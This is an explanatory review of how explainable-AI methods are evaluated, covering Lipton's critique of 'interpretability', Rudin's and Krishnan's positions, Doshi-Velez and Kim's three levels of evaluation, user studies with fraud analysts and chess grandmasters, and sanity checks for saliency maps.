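# Explainable-AI standards for judging interpretability by its uses

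## Why people wanted interpretable models, and Lipton's objection to the term

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the academic field that builds and studies explanations of machine-learning models. Much of its early work concerned classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. A classifier might label a chest X-ray "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", or a loan application "will repay" or "will default". A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until its answers fit a large set of labelled examples, so nobody writes the classifier's rules by hand. The developers then measure its accuracy on a test set of examples held back from training.

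By the mid-2010s, the most accurate models for many tasks were deep neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees. People called them black boxes because an engineer could read every weight in one and still not know why it gave a particular answer. There were too many weights, and they interacted in too many ways. Some simpler models were black boxes only because the companies that sold them kept them secret.

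Researchers responded with tools that explain a finished model. A saliency map marks the parts of an input, usually pixels, said to matter most for the output. A local surrogate is a small, readable model that imitates the large one around a single case. The best known is LIME. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates it with a flu diagnosis, where the doctor sees that sneezing and headache counted towards flu and the lack of fatigue counted against it.

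The demand for interpretable models came from people who had to defend their decisions. Doctors did not want to act on a risk score they could not check. American courts were using software to predict which defendants would offend again, and critics asked whether the scores discriminated by race. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricted fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, and many commentators interpreted it as granting a "right to explanation".

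Three academic papers published between 2016 and 2018 addressed what such explanations are for and how to tell whether they work. Zachary Lipton wrote the first. In the second, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed three levels of evaluation, and in the third, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps experimentally.

### Five goals behind one word

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. Lipton inferred what they might want from the limits of test scores, which are computed only from a model's predictions and the correct labels. If a hospital has a model's test score and still asks for an interpretation, the hospital has some goal that the score does not capture. An employer who screens applicants by algorithm, for example, wants productive staff but also wants the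 screening to be legal and ethical, and nobody knows how to write legality and ethics into the quantity that the training algorithm optimizes.

The inference shows that a further goal exists, but not that the goal is a good one. Lipton allows that a wish for transparency may be no more than "a concession to institutional biases against new methods". So the goals need to be examined separately, and Lipton found five of them in the literature.

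Trust is the most common reason given for wanting interpretable models, and the vaguest. If it means confidence that the model is accurate, the test score already supplies it and interpretation adds nothing. If it means feeling at ease, an interpretation might help without making anyone safer. A more useful reading is confidence that the model will perform well on the real objective when that differs from the training objective. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. But LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

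Scientists also look inside predictive models for hints about causes, as when a regression links smoking to lung cancer. These models learn only associations, which an unobserved factor may explain, so an interpretation can at best suggest a hypothesis to test by experiment.

Transferability is a model's capacity to keep working when conditions change. Lipton cites what became the field's stock example, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe in full in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. In the mid-1990s, a large project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks did best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple linear method. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor.)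 A less accurate system in the same project learned readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of death.

The rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia fit the data because hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used the rule to keep asthmatics out of hospital would have taken away the care that made the rule true. Testing the model's accuracy on held-out patients could not reveal this problem, because those patients had received the same care and a model that learned the pattern would have scored better.

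The project team assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too. It knew several ways to fix that fault, but decided against using the networks because nobody could tell what similar patterns they contained. For example, pregnant women might also have received faster treatment and looked safe. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team could find that weight and change its sign. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a readable model to data on 14,199 of the patients. They found the asthma effect again, along with two similarly suspicious effects that the first project had missed, in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to protect patients. In each case, someone with medical knowledge had to look at the term to recognize that it was absurd.

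Informativeness, the fourth goal, applies when a model advises a person who makes the decision. A student who asks an adviser where to submit a paper learns little from just the name of a conference. Similarly, a doctor may learn more from a diagnosis that comes with similar past cases than from the diagnosis alone, even if the cases don't show how the model works.

The last reason was fair and ethical decision-making. Accuracy figures give little assurance that a score for predicting reoffending does not discriminate by race. European rules also suggested that people should be able to contest automated decisions. Lipton argues that a useful explanation would therefore have to make claims that someone could show to be false, and offer a way to change the decision if they were. The technical literature had mostly ignored this requirement.

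### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

The methods fell into two groups, transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency means understanding how the model works. A post-hoc explanation is information that someone draws from a trained model, and it need not show how the model computes its answer.

Lipton distinguishes three kinds of transparency by what a person understands. *Simulatability* means that a person can work through every calculation in the model, from the input and parameters to the prediction, in reasonable time. *Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. *Algorithmic transparency* means understanding the training procedure, for instance through a proof that it will settle on a single solution, which exists for linear models but not for deep networks.

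A model can have one of these properties and lack another, which is why Lipton rejects the common belief that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. Suppose a bank has two loan models. One is linear, with 5,000 engineered features such as "logarithm of the 90-day balance divided by the regional median". To check one decision by hand, a clerk must do 5,000 multiplications and 5,000 additions, which takes nearly fourteen hours at five seconds a step. The other is a tiny neural network with three inputs (income, debt and late payments), two hidden units and one output. Checking its decision takes eight multiplications, eight additions and two comparisons with zero, or a minute and a half at the same pace. The network is therefore more simulatable. The linear model is still algorithmically transparent, but its odd features also make it less decomposable. Lipton thinks this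 tradeoff is typical, because linear models often need heavily engineered features to match the accuracy of deep ones.

Readers can misinterpret the weights even in a decomposable model. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. A model too large to simulate may still be understandable one case at a time. Caruana and colleagues built a model of hospital readmission with more than 4,000 terms. Because the model adds its terms together, they could sort the terms for a given patient and see which ones raised the predicted risk most. For one patient, the model predicted a 93% risk of readmission, mainly because of a long record of recent hospital stays.

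Lipton's survey describes four kinds of post-hoc explanation, including text, visualizations, and examples. Text explanations often come from a second model trained to produce them. In one system, the second model learned to imitate what human players had said about their moves in a game, so its sentences could sound right without describing how the first model chose its moves. Visualizations include maps that place similar inputs close together, and images altered to excite a chosen part of a network. Explanations by example list the training cases that the model represents most similarly to the present one, much as doctors cite case studies.

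Local explanations, the fourth kind, include saliency maps and LIME. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) bases its gradient saliency map on a linear approximation. A network's score S for a class is a complicated function of the image I, but very close to a particular image, S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w is the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel. The map shows the size of w at each pixel, so bright areas are those where a small change would move the score most. Lipton points out that the approximation holds only locally and that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

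LIME needs no access to derivatives. It makes many altered copies of the input by deleting words or greying out patches, records the black box's output for each, and fits a small linear model g to those outputs by minimizing L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). f is the black box, L is the error with which g reproduces f on the altered copies, π gives more weight to copies close to the original, and Ω penalizes complexity, in practice by capping the number of words or patches. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if f is highly nonlinear even near the case in question, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

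### What Lipton asks of a claim

Lipton concludes that anyone who calls a model or method interpretable must "fix a specific definition". If the definition is a form of transparency, they can show directly that the model has it, as counting the clerk's steps did for the two loan models. If the claim concerns a post-hoc explanation, they must name a clear objective and give evidence that the explanation achieves it.

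Lipton demands less than later critics such as Stephen Casper would. He does not say that all interpretability must be shown to be useful in an application, so a researcher may show that a model is simulatable and stop there. A claim can therefore meet his standard and be of no use to anyone. Lipton also leaves open what should count as evidence for a post-hoc method.

Developers need some evidence that an explanation is good, because people are easily satisfied. Lipton warns that developers who optimize explanations to satisfy their audience may end up, deliberately or not, producing plausible falsehoods. He compares this to admissions officers citing "leadership" or "originality" to cover racial or gender discrimination. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) describes later research that supports part of this worry. In an experiment by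 Malin Eiband and colleagues, explanations with no content produced about as much self-reported trust as real ones, so a survey of users' trust is poor evidence that an explanation is good.

In a short follow-up a year later, *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, Lipton (2017) attributed the confusion to researchers producing solutions before anyone had defined the problems. They justified their methods by what doctors supposedly would not accept, yet few had asked doctors what they wanted. Some demands might be impossible to meet. If applicants want a lender's software to understand what a loan is, no explanation technique can help, because a classifier trained on repayment records has no such understanding. Critics also blamed neural networks for faults that linear models share, such as failing to tell essential correlations from spurious ones.

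### Rudin: use models that need no explanation

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would give up post-hoc explanation where the stakes are high. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that such explanations "must be wrong" somewhere, because an explanation that matched the black box everywhere could replace it. Even an explanation that predicts the black box's outputs well may misdescribe how it computes them. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race. A surrogate could reproduce its outputs with a rule about race that the model never used.

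Rudin also denies that a model must be opaque to be accurate. The main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score with more than 130 inputs that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model of three rules did about as well. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later survey, proposes a stricter rule, under which the deployer must prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists.

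Much of this is compatible with Lipton. Rudin agrees that interpretability has no all-purpose definition and varies by domain. The COMPAS comparison is strong evidence about tabular data with meaningful features, but weaker evidence about deep networks, because COMPAS is opaque mainly because it is secret. According to Rudin, its documentation suggests that it would be readable if its owner published it. For medical images, Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, doubts that simple architectures are feasible and puts more hope in deep networks with some interpretable components.

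The mandate gives no guidance for cases where accuracy and readability conflict. *Stop comparing spells*, a defence of mechanistic reasoning in medicine, imagines two warning systems for cardiac arrest in intensive care. One uses five well-understood variables and catches 75% of cases, and the other uses hundreds of variables in combinations nobody can fully interpret and catches 85%. The paper replies that such gaps often exist because too little effort went into the readable model, which is plausible but doesn't address cases where that effort has failed to close the gap.

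An explanation with imperfect fidelity can still be useful. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study by Julian Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the AI system came with saliency maps than without them. This is the kind of evidence Lipton asks for, a measured gain on a stated objective. It supports using saliency maps for that task but does not show that the maps described the network's reasoning correctly.

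### Krishnan: pursue the goals directly

The philosopher Maya Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, agrees with Lipton that the word lacks a precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, and also objects to the demand for interpretability itself. Krishnan argues that interpretability is in many cases only a means to something else, such as justification or non-discrimination, and that insisting on it mistakes one possible solution for the problem. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2021), in *What is Interpretability?*, have since defined interpreting as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. Their definition answers the complaint that the term is vague, but it doesn't address Krishnan's argument that interpretability is often only a means.

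Krishnan's case looks good for several of the goals when they are considered separately. A doctor can justify relying on a tool by its record in trials, as doctors do with drugs whose mechanism nobody knows. An auditor can compare a model's error rates for different racial groups without examining its internal workings. An account of a network's inner causes may not supply a justification, either. Krishnan compares it to a person who, when asked the reason for an answer, describes how their neurons fired. Pedeferri (2021), summarizing Krishnan's paper, notes that Krishnan does not go so far as to call for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

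Lipton is closer to this position than the contrast suggests. In Lipton's account, interpretation serves goals that people "struggle to model formally". The first item on Lipton's list of future work is to build better objectives and performance measures, which would shrink the gap that makes people ask for interpretations.

That leaves the goals nobody can measure yet and the faults nobody has thought to look for. To audit a model by group, someone has to choose the groups. Grote describes a study of deep networks that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of them relied on text markers, image edges or the position of the patient's shoulders. Grote also points out that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in a new hospital. A large enough trial there might reveal such a fault, though in some cases only after patients had been harmed.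 The pneumonia team could have tested its neural networks on asthma once the readable rules had drawn attention to it. But the team had only a guess about pregnancy, and it had no list of what else to test for.

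## Doshi-Velez and Kim's three ways to evaluate explanations

The pneumonia team could not list everything its networks might have got wrong. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call this kind of gap *incompleteness* and argue that it is why people need explanations. A problem is incomplete when the people who set it cannot express everything they want from the system as a formal objective or test. The mismatch Lipton describes between test scores and real goals is one form of incompleteness.

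Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can calculate how uncertain it is and plan for it. Similarly, a bank's model might put an applicant's risk of default at 12%, with a margin of error of 3 points because the bank has lent to few people like her. More data would narrow that margin. But if the bank's records cover only people whom earlier loan officers approved, the estimate may also be off by an amount nobody can calculate, and the margin doesn't include that error.

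Doshi-Velez and Kim give five cases of incompleteness. Scientists want knowledge, but nobody can fully define it, so they ask for explanations they can turn into knowledge. In safety work, engineers cannot list every situation in which a complex system might fail. In ethics, an idea of fairness may be too abstract to encode, or there may be a bias that nobody considered. For instance, researchers unintentionally built gender bias into word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) and noticed it only afterwards. Objectives can also be mismatched, as when a clinical system optimizes cholesterol control and ignores whether patients will keep to the treatment. The last case is a trade-off between two well-defined goals, such as privacy and accurate prediction, when nobody fully knows how one affects the other. This case fits the argument less well than the others, since an explanation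 of a model does not tell anyone how much privacy to give up.

Some systems need no explanation, either because their mistakes have no serious consequences or because people have studied and tested the problem so thoroughly that they trust the system despite its imperfections. Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples are ad servers, postal-code sorters and aircraft collision avoidance systems. They also note that researchers who found formal definitions of fairness and privacy made progress without interpretability. Krishnan later makes a similar argument.

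### One loan system at three levels

In 2017, researchers usually supported a claim of interpretability in one of two ways. Some showed that a system was useful and inferred that it must be interpretable. Others declared that a class of models, such as short lists of rules, was interpretable and then looked for the most accurate model in that class. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought both approaches were reasonable but limited, because both relied on "you'll know it when you see it". Neither could show whether a model that uses few features is easier to understand than one that compares each case with a few typical examples, called prototypes. They therefore proposed three levels of evaluation.

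Suppose a bank's model scores loan applications, a loan officer makes each decision, and a new tool lists the factors that affected the score most.

An *application-grounded evaluation* tests the tool on the officers' real work. The bank could ask 45 officers to judge 40 past loans each, all with outcomes it already knows. Fifteen officers see only the model's score, fifteen also see the tool's explanation, and fifteen see the score with a note by an experienced colleague. At six minutes a loan, this takes the officers 180 hours in total. If they make the wrong decision on 20% of loans with the score alone, 15% with the tool and 14% with the colleague's notes, the tool has reduced errors in the job it was built for. The test includes the notes because Doshi-Velez and Kim consider human-produced explanations an important baseline. If neither the tool nor the notes had helped, there might be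 little room for any explanation to improve decisions on this task.

In a *human-grounded evaluation*, people do a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one. The bank could recruit 300 members of the public for 15 minutes each, or 75 hours of much cheaper time. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three tasks:

- In *forced choice*, participants see two explanations of the same decision and pick the better one.
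- In *forward simulation*, they see an application and an explanation and predict the model's decision, whether or not that decision is right.
- In *counterfactual simulation*, they also see the decision, say a refusal, and must name a change to the application that would turn it into an approval.

If participants correctly predict the model's decision 80% of the time with the explanation and 65% without it, they have learned something about the model, but loan officers might not make better lending decisions with the same explanation. A forced-choice test, in which people pick the better of two explanations, gives even weaker evidence because they may prefer one that misleads them.

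A *functionally-grounded evaluation* involves no people. The bank scores the explanations by a formal measure, such as how many factors they list or how closely they reproduce the model's output, which takes some computing time. Listing three factors instead of eight, with equal fidelity, would be a good result if shorter lists are easier to use, but someone must already have shown that they are. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore think these proxy measures suit methods that researchers have already validated with people. They also accept them when a method is not yet mature or when an experiment on people would be unethical.

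As a general rule, Doshi-Velez and Kim say, the evaluation should match the claim. A researcher who claims that a tool helps loan officers should test it with loan officers, or at least with people doing a closely related task. If the claim is only a faster way to fit short rule lists, the researcher can report formal measures alone.

### Predicting which explanations will help

Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted results at one level to predict results at another. They imagined a matrix with a row for each real task and a column for each method of explanation, where each cell records how well people did the task with that method. Statistical techniques could then look for a few hidden factors behind the numbers and predict the empty cells, much as a film service predicts ratings. With invented numbers for how much each method raises people's accuracy, a small matrix might look like this:

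| | Short decision trees | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Task A | +6 points | +4 points |
| Task B | +3 points | not tested |

The simplest model has one factor, so each gain is a number for the task multiplied by a number for the method. The trees help half as much on task B as on task A, so the model predicts that prototypes will too, for a gain of 4 × 3/6 = 2 points. The prediction would fail if, for example, task B required comparisons with past cases, which prototypes supply and trees do not. The researchers couldn't tell this from three results, so they would have to run the fourth experiment or fill in a larger matrix.

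Filling a larger matrix takes a lot of work because every cell is an experiment in a real application. Twenty tasks and ten methods make 200 cells, and if each cell needed as much work as the loan experiment, filling them all would take 36,000 hours of experts' time. Even if one factor explained all the results and the measurements were exact, researchers would need at least 29 experiments to predict the remaining cells.

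To save money, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed guessing the factors and testing the guesses in human-grounded experiments. Tasks might differ in the user's available time and expertise, and in whether the user needs to understand one decision or the whole model. Preventing medical errors at the bedside and spotting abusive posts on social media may call for similar explanations, because both require a quick decision about a single case. Methods might differ in how many pieces of information they present, what kind they are, and how they combine.

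The plan depends on results on simple tasks predicting results on real ones, and the evidence on forward simulation is discouraging. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which people's success at predicting a model's output did not predict how much the explanations helped them with a real decision. Another way to save money is to screen explanations by computer. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes training a program to do the user's task from the information in the explanation. If the program fails, the explanation may lack the necessary information, and researchers can drop it before they pay for a user study. A program's success is weaker evidence, since people may be unable to use the same information.

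### Measuring a goal that nobody can specify

Doshi-Velez and Kim's two main ideas are in tension. People need explanations when they cannot fully specify the goal, but an application-grounded evaluation needs a goal that the experimenter can measure. In the loan experiment, the bank counted wrong lending decisions. If it cared only about those, it could train and test the model on them directly and, according to the paper, would have little need for explanations. If the bank also worries about kinds of unfairness it has not thought of, it cannot learn from the experiment whether officers would notice them.

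An experimenter can partly solve this problem by planting a flaw. The bank could alter the training records so that the model penalizes applicants from one branch, tell the officers nothing, and count how many of them discover the flaw with and without the tool. The experimenter then knows what to measure, even though the officers do not know what to look for. Interpretability researchers later built benchmarks this way. But an experimenter can plant only flaws that someone has thought of, and these may be easier to find than flaws that arise by accident.

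### How often researchers used human studies

Few papers on explainable AI report a test with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database of publications and found 18,254 papers with keywords about explainability. Of these, 253 also used terms that suggested human testing. The team read those 253, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 included a human study, 0.7% of the original total.

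That percentage probably makes the field look worse than it is. The search counted any paper whose title or abstract placed a word like "explainable", "understandable" or "transparent" next to "AI" or "machine learning". Such a paper may apply an existing tool to a new dataset, or discuss regulation, without proposing any explanation to test. The search for human studies included phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not "user study", so it could have missed papers that used only that common phrase. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would leave the share at 7%. They also cite Meike Nauta and colleagues' earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five papers tested explanations with users.

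Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule also does not require a human study every time. A paper that improves a validated class of models can use formal measures, and the 0.7% figure does not separate such papers from those that claimed to help people but never checked. The closer reading of the papers gives stronger evidence of poor evaluation. Of the 237 relevant papers that mentioned human testing, 109 had not evaluated their explanations with people. Among the 128 that had, 13 did not report how many people took part, and many studies only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or only compared it with an obviously worse one.

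### Two experiments with fraud analysts

Application-grounded studies are rarer still. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, found that researchers who explain language models seldom attempt them. In one of the best-documented cases, two experiments on the same fraud-detection task led to different conclusions.

An online retailer used a model to score the risk that each purchase was fraudulent, and analysts reviewed the doubtful ones. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) asked three of these analysts to judge 1,300 past transactions, half of them fraudulent. The analysts first saw only the transaction details, then the details with the model's score, and finally both with an explanation. Each explanation listed the six features that had contributed most to the score, according to LIME or one of two similar methods,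 SHAP and TreeInterpreter.

With the details alone, the analysts were right 62.0% of the time and took about 60 seconds per transaction. The score cut the time to 45 seconds but lowered accuracy to 51.0%, about the same as guessing. With explanations, accuracy was between 56.5% and 59.7%, depending on the method. The explanations seemed to restore some of the accuracy lost with the score, but this gain was not statistically significant.

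Amarasinghe and colleagues ran a second, more realistic experiment with the same analysts. They used the true fraud rate for doubtful transactions, 15%, and let the analysts refer difficult cases to a senior colleague. They also increased the sample to 500 transactions in each of seven conditions. Two of the conditions used sham explanations, built from random features or from irrelevant ones such as the last digits of an internet address.

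They also replaced accuracy with the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. Blocking a legitimate $100 order counted as an $80 loss, made up of $50 for an even chance of losing the sale and $30 for a 10% chance of losing $300 in future business. Approving a fraudulent $100 order counted as a $300 loss. Accuracy treats these mistakes as equal. At a 15% fraud rate, an analyst who approved every order would be about 85% accurate, which is better than the real analysts did in any condition.

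On this measure, the analysts lost 8.9% of possible revenue with the score alone, between 9.7% and 11.6% with the real explanations, and 9.0% and 9.7% with the two sham explanations. The differences between the real explanations and the score alone were not statistically significant. The explanations slowed the analysts down, from 51 seconds per transaction to between 58 and 67. They also made the analysts more confident, who were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME. The sham explanations did not raise confidence in this way, so the analysts could apparently tell good explanations from bad ones, but this did not improve their decisions.

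The second experiment is better evidence about the retailer's actual work, though it involved only three people, who went through the main stages in a fixed order. Practice may therefore have affected the results, and by the end they may have learned to ignore the explanations. The negative result also applies only to short lists of features on this task. The new measure alone cannot explain why the studies disagree, because explanations did not improve plain accuracy in the second one either. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the artificial fraud rate also mattered, since analysts who expect little fraud will do badly when half the cases are fraudulent.

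### Teaching chess grandmasters

Scientific understanding is harder to score than fraud detection. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev, Been Kim and colleagues found a way to measure it in chess. They wanted to know whether the best human players could learn concepts from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became stronger than any human by playing against itself.

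Schut et al. represented a concept as a direction v in AlphaZero's internal activations, the numbers its network computes for a position. To find v, they compared the activations z⁺ along a line of play AlphaZero preferred with the activations z⁻ along a line it rejected. They chose the v with the smallest sum of absolute values, ‖v‖₁, such that v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step. They kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and it fitted AlphaZero's own games better than human games.

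Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts each. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. All four improved, and together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and in 24 of 51 afterwards. Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

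This avoids the problem of defining knowledge, because the players only had to use a concept in a new position and nobody had to put it into words. The evidence that they learned the particular concepts is weaker. When the team taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, it compared lessons on a concept with lessons on random positions from AlphaZero's games. It made no such comparison for the grandmasters, who may have improved because they learned to look for strange moves in general, or because the later puzzles were easier. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

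### Tying methods and measures to particular uses

Valerie Chen and colleagues proposed a more modest aim for the field in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a 2021 article with the same main title as the survey mentioned earlier. They compare explanation methods to a doctor's instruments: an X-ray can reveal a broken bone and a heart monitor an irregular rhythm, but neither lets the doctor "understand" a patient's health as a whole. They argue that researchers should stop offering methods for broad purposes like trust or debugging and establish which method works for which narrow use.

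In their workflow, researchers and users first agree on a specific problem, then choose candidate methods, then test whether the methods solve it. For example, a bank might want to tell a rejected applicant which affordable changes would get the loan approved. A developer of image classifiers might want to find out whether a model detects one object by relying on another that often appears beside it. A method that finds this fault may be useless for other kinds of debugging. The proposal makes the rows of Doshi-Velez and Kim's matrix much narrower, so each result is easier to interpret but more experiments are needed.

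By 2026, the field had still not connected its formal measures to uses. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 77% proposed new methods and 56% claimed to test faithfulness (whether an explanation reflects what the model does), but only 11% included a user study. These figures are approximate, because the language model's answers matched human readers' on 88% of a small sample. The team also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About three-quarters said the methods had helped at least moderately, but 44% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

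Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend testing each automated measure against people's performance on a specific task before relying on it. Doshi-Velez and Kim had also asked for validation with people, but Moshkovitz and colleagues stress that validation on one task may not carry over to another. For example, short explanations might help a loan officer with a queue of applicants but hinder an auditor looking for discrimination. Moshkovitz and colleagues apply their recommendation mainly to methods that claim to be useful to someone, and exempt research that studies models' internals mainly for scientific understanding.

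Doshi-Velez and Kim do not think usefulness can replace faithfulness in most cases, because an explanation that claims to describe a model has to be consistent with it. Researchers have several tests for this, including some that randomize the model's weights. The tests check different properties, so a method can pass one and fail another.

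## Testing saliency maps on randomized models

If a saliency map shows what a network has learned, erasing that learning should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, including Been Kim, built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The tests are a form of functionally-grounded evaluation because they involve no people, and they can only disqualify a method.

Every explanation method has some invariances, meaning changes to the model or the data that leave its output the same. If a method draws the same map whatever the network's weights are, an engineer might still learn something about the network's architecture from the map. But she cannot use it to find faults in what the network learned, because training changes only the weights. She can therefore reject the method for debugging even if it has other uses.

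An edge detector is the extreme case because it marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. When Adebayo and colleagues ran one on photographs, the results looked strikingly like some saliency maps. An edge map of a bird outlines the bird, and a viewer who knows that the network classified the image as a bird may mistake the outline for an explanation of that classification.

### The methods under test

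The main methods were the gradient map described earlier, written ∂S/∂x for a class score S and an image x, and four variations on it:

- *Gradient-times-input*, x ⊙ ∂S/∂x, multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value.
- *Integrated Gradients* averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image x̄, usually black, to the real image, and multiplies the average by x − x̄.
- *Guided Backpropagation* computes the gradient backwards through the network but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU, a unit that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.
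- *GradCAM* makes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, weighting each of that layer's feature maps by its average effect on the class score.

Guided GradCAM multiplies the last two maps together, pixel by pixel.

### Randomizing the weights

For the first test, the team took Inception v3, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 steps, starting with the layer that produces the answer and working down until no learned weights were left. After each step they drew the maps again and compared them with the originals. They did the same with smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing), and tried randomizing a single layer at a time while the others kept their trained weights.

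The gradient and GradCAM maps changed when the team randomized the network, so these methods passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same no matter how much of the network the team randomized.

Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input gave mixed results. The shape of a bird remained visible after several blocks of weights were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by the absolute size of their scores stayed similar. But the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

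A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a linear model scores an image of four pixels, x = (5, 4, 0, 0), with weights (2, −3, 1, 4), and someone replaces the weights with (−1, 2, −3, 1). The gradient of a linear model is just its weights, so the gradient map is completely new. Gradient-times-input goes from (10, −12, 0, 0) to (−5, 8, 0, 0). The second pixel still has the largest absolute value, the first comes next, and the two black pixels are still zero. A picture that shows only absolute values would look much the same, although both signs have flipped. Integrated Gradients behaves identically here, since for a linear model it equals (x − x̄) ⊙ w, and the baseline is black. (The paper prints an extra factor of one half, which does not affect the point.)

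### Randomizing the labels

In the second test, the team randomized the training data by shuffling the labels of the MNIST and Fashion MNIST images, so that a picture of a 7 might carry the label 2. They then trained new networks to more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled labels. Because these labels had no pattern to learn, the networks could only memorize them, and the networks did no better than guessing on new images. If an explanation looks the same for such a network as for a properly trained one, it cannot be describing the relationship between images and their true labels.

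Gradient and GradCAM maps again changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation's maps changed somewhat this time but still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer. Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input maps again kept the digit's shape, but their signs changed. An analyst looking only at the pictures could have mistaken them for explanations of a working classifier.

### Why an untrained network draws edges

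Adebayo and colleagues traced part of the problem to the architecture. They analysed a tiny network that slides one random 3×3 filter over an image, replaces negative results with zero and adds up the rest. The filter covers each pixel at nine positions, and the pixel's gradient is the sum of the weights that fall on it at the positions where the result is positive. In an area of uniform brightness, all nine positions give the same result, so every pixel there gets the same gradient. Near an edge, some positions give positive results and others do not, so the gradient differs and the edge shows up in the map, even though the network is untrained. The team suggested, without proving it, that something similar happens in deeper networks.

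Passing the tests is weak evidence for a method. A program that used a network's weights to seed a random pattern would pass both tests, because new weights would give a new pattern, but it would explain nothing. A map that is sensitive to the weights can also be unreliable. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, cites work by Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and colleagues in which tiny changes to an image altered the map arbitrarily while the network's output hardly changed.

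A saliency map that fails the randomization test may still help with some uses. The radiologists who found lung lesions more accurately with saliency maps might have benefited even from a map that failed, if it drew their attention to the right area.

### Whether the maps help people find faults

The 2018 paper had declared some explanation methods unfit for debugging models. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested explanations on that task by planting known faults in image classifiers. In one experiment, they pasted every bird in the training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds, and could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy when the picture contained no animal. The saliency maps highlighted the backgrounds, but they were much less useful for finding mislabelled training images, because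 the map for an image looked similar whether the network had trained on the right label or the wrong one.

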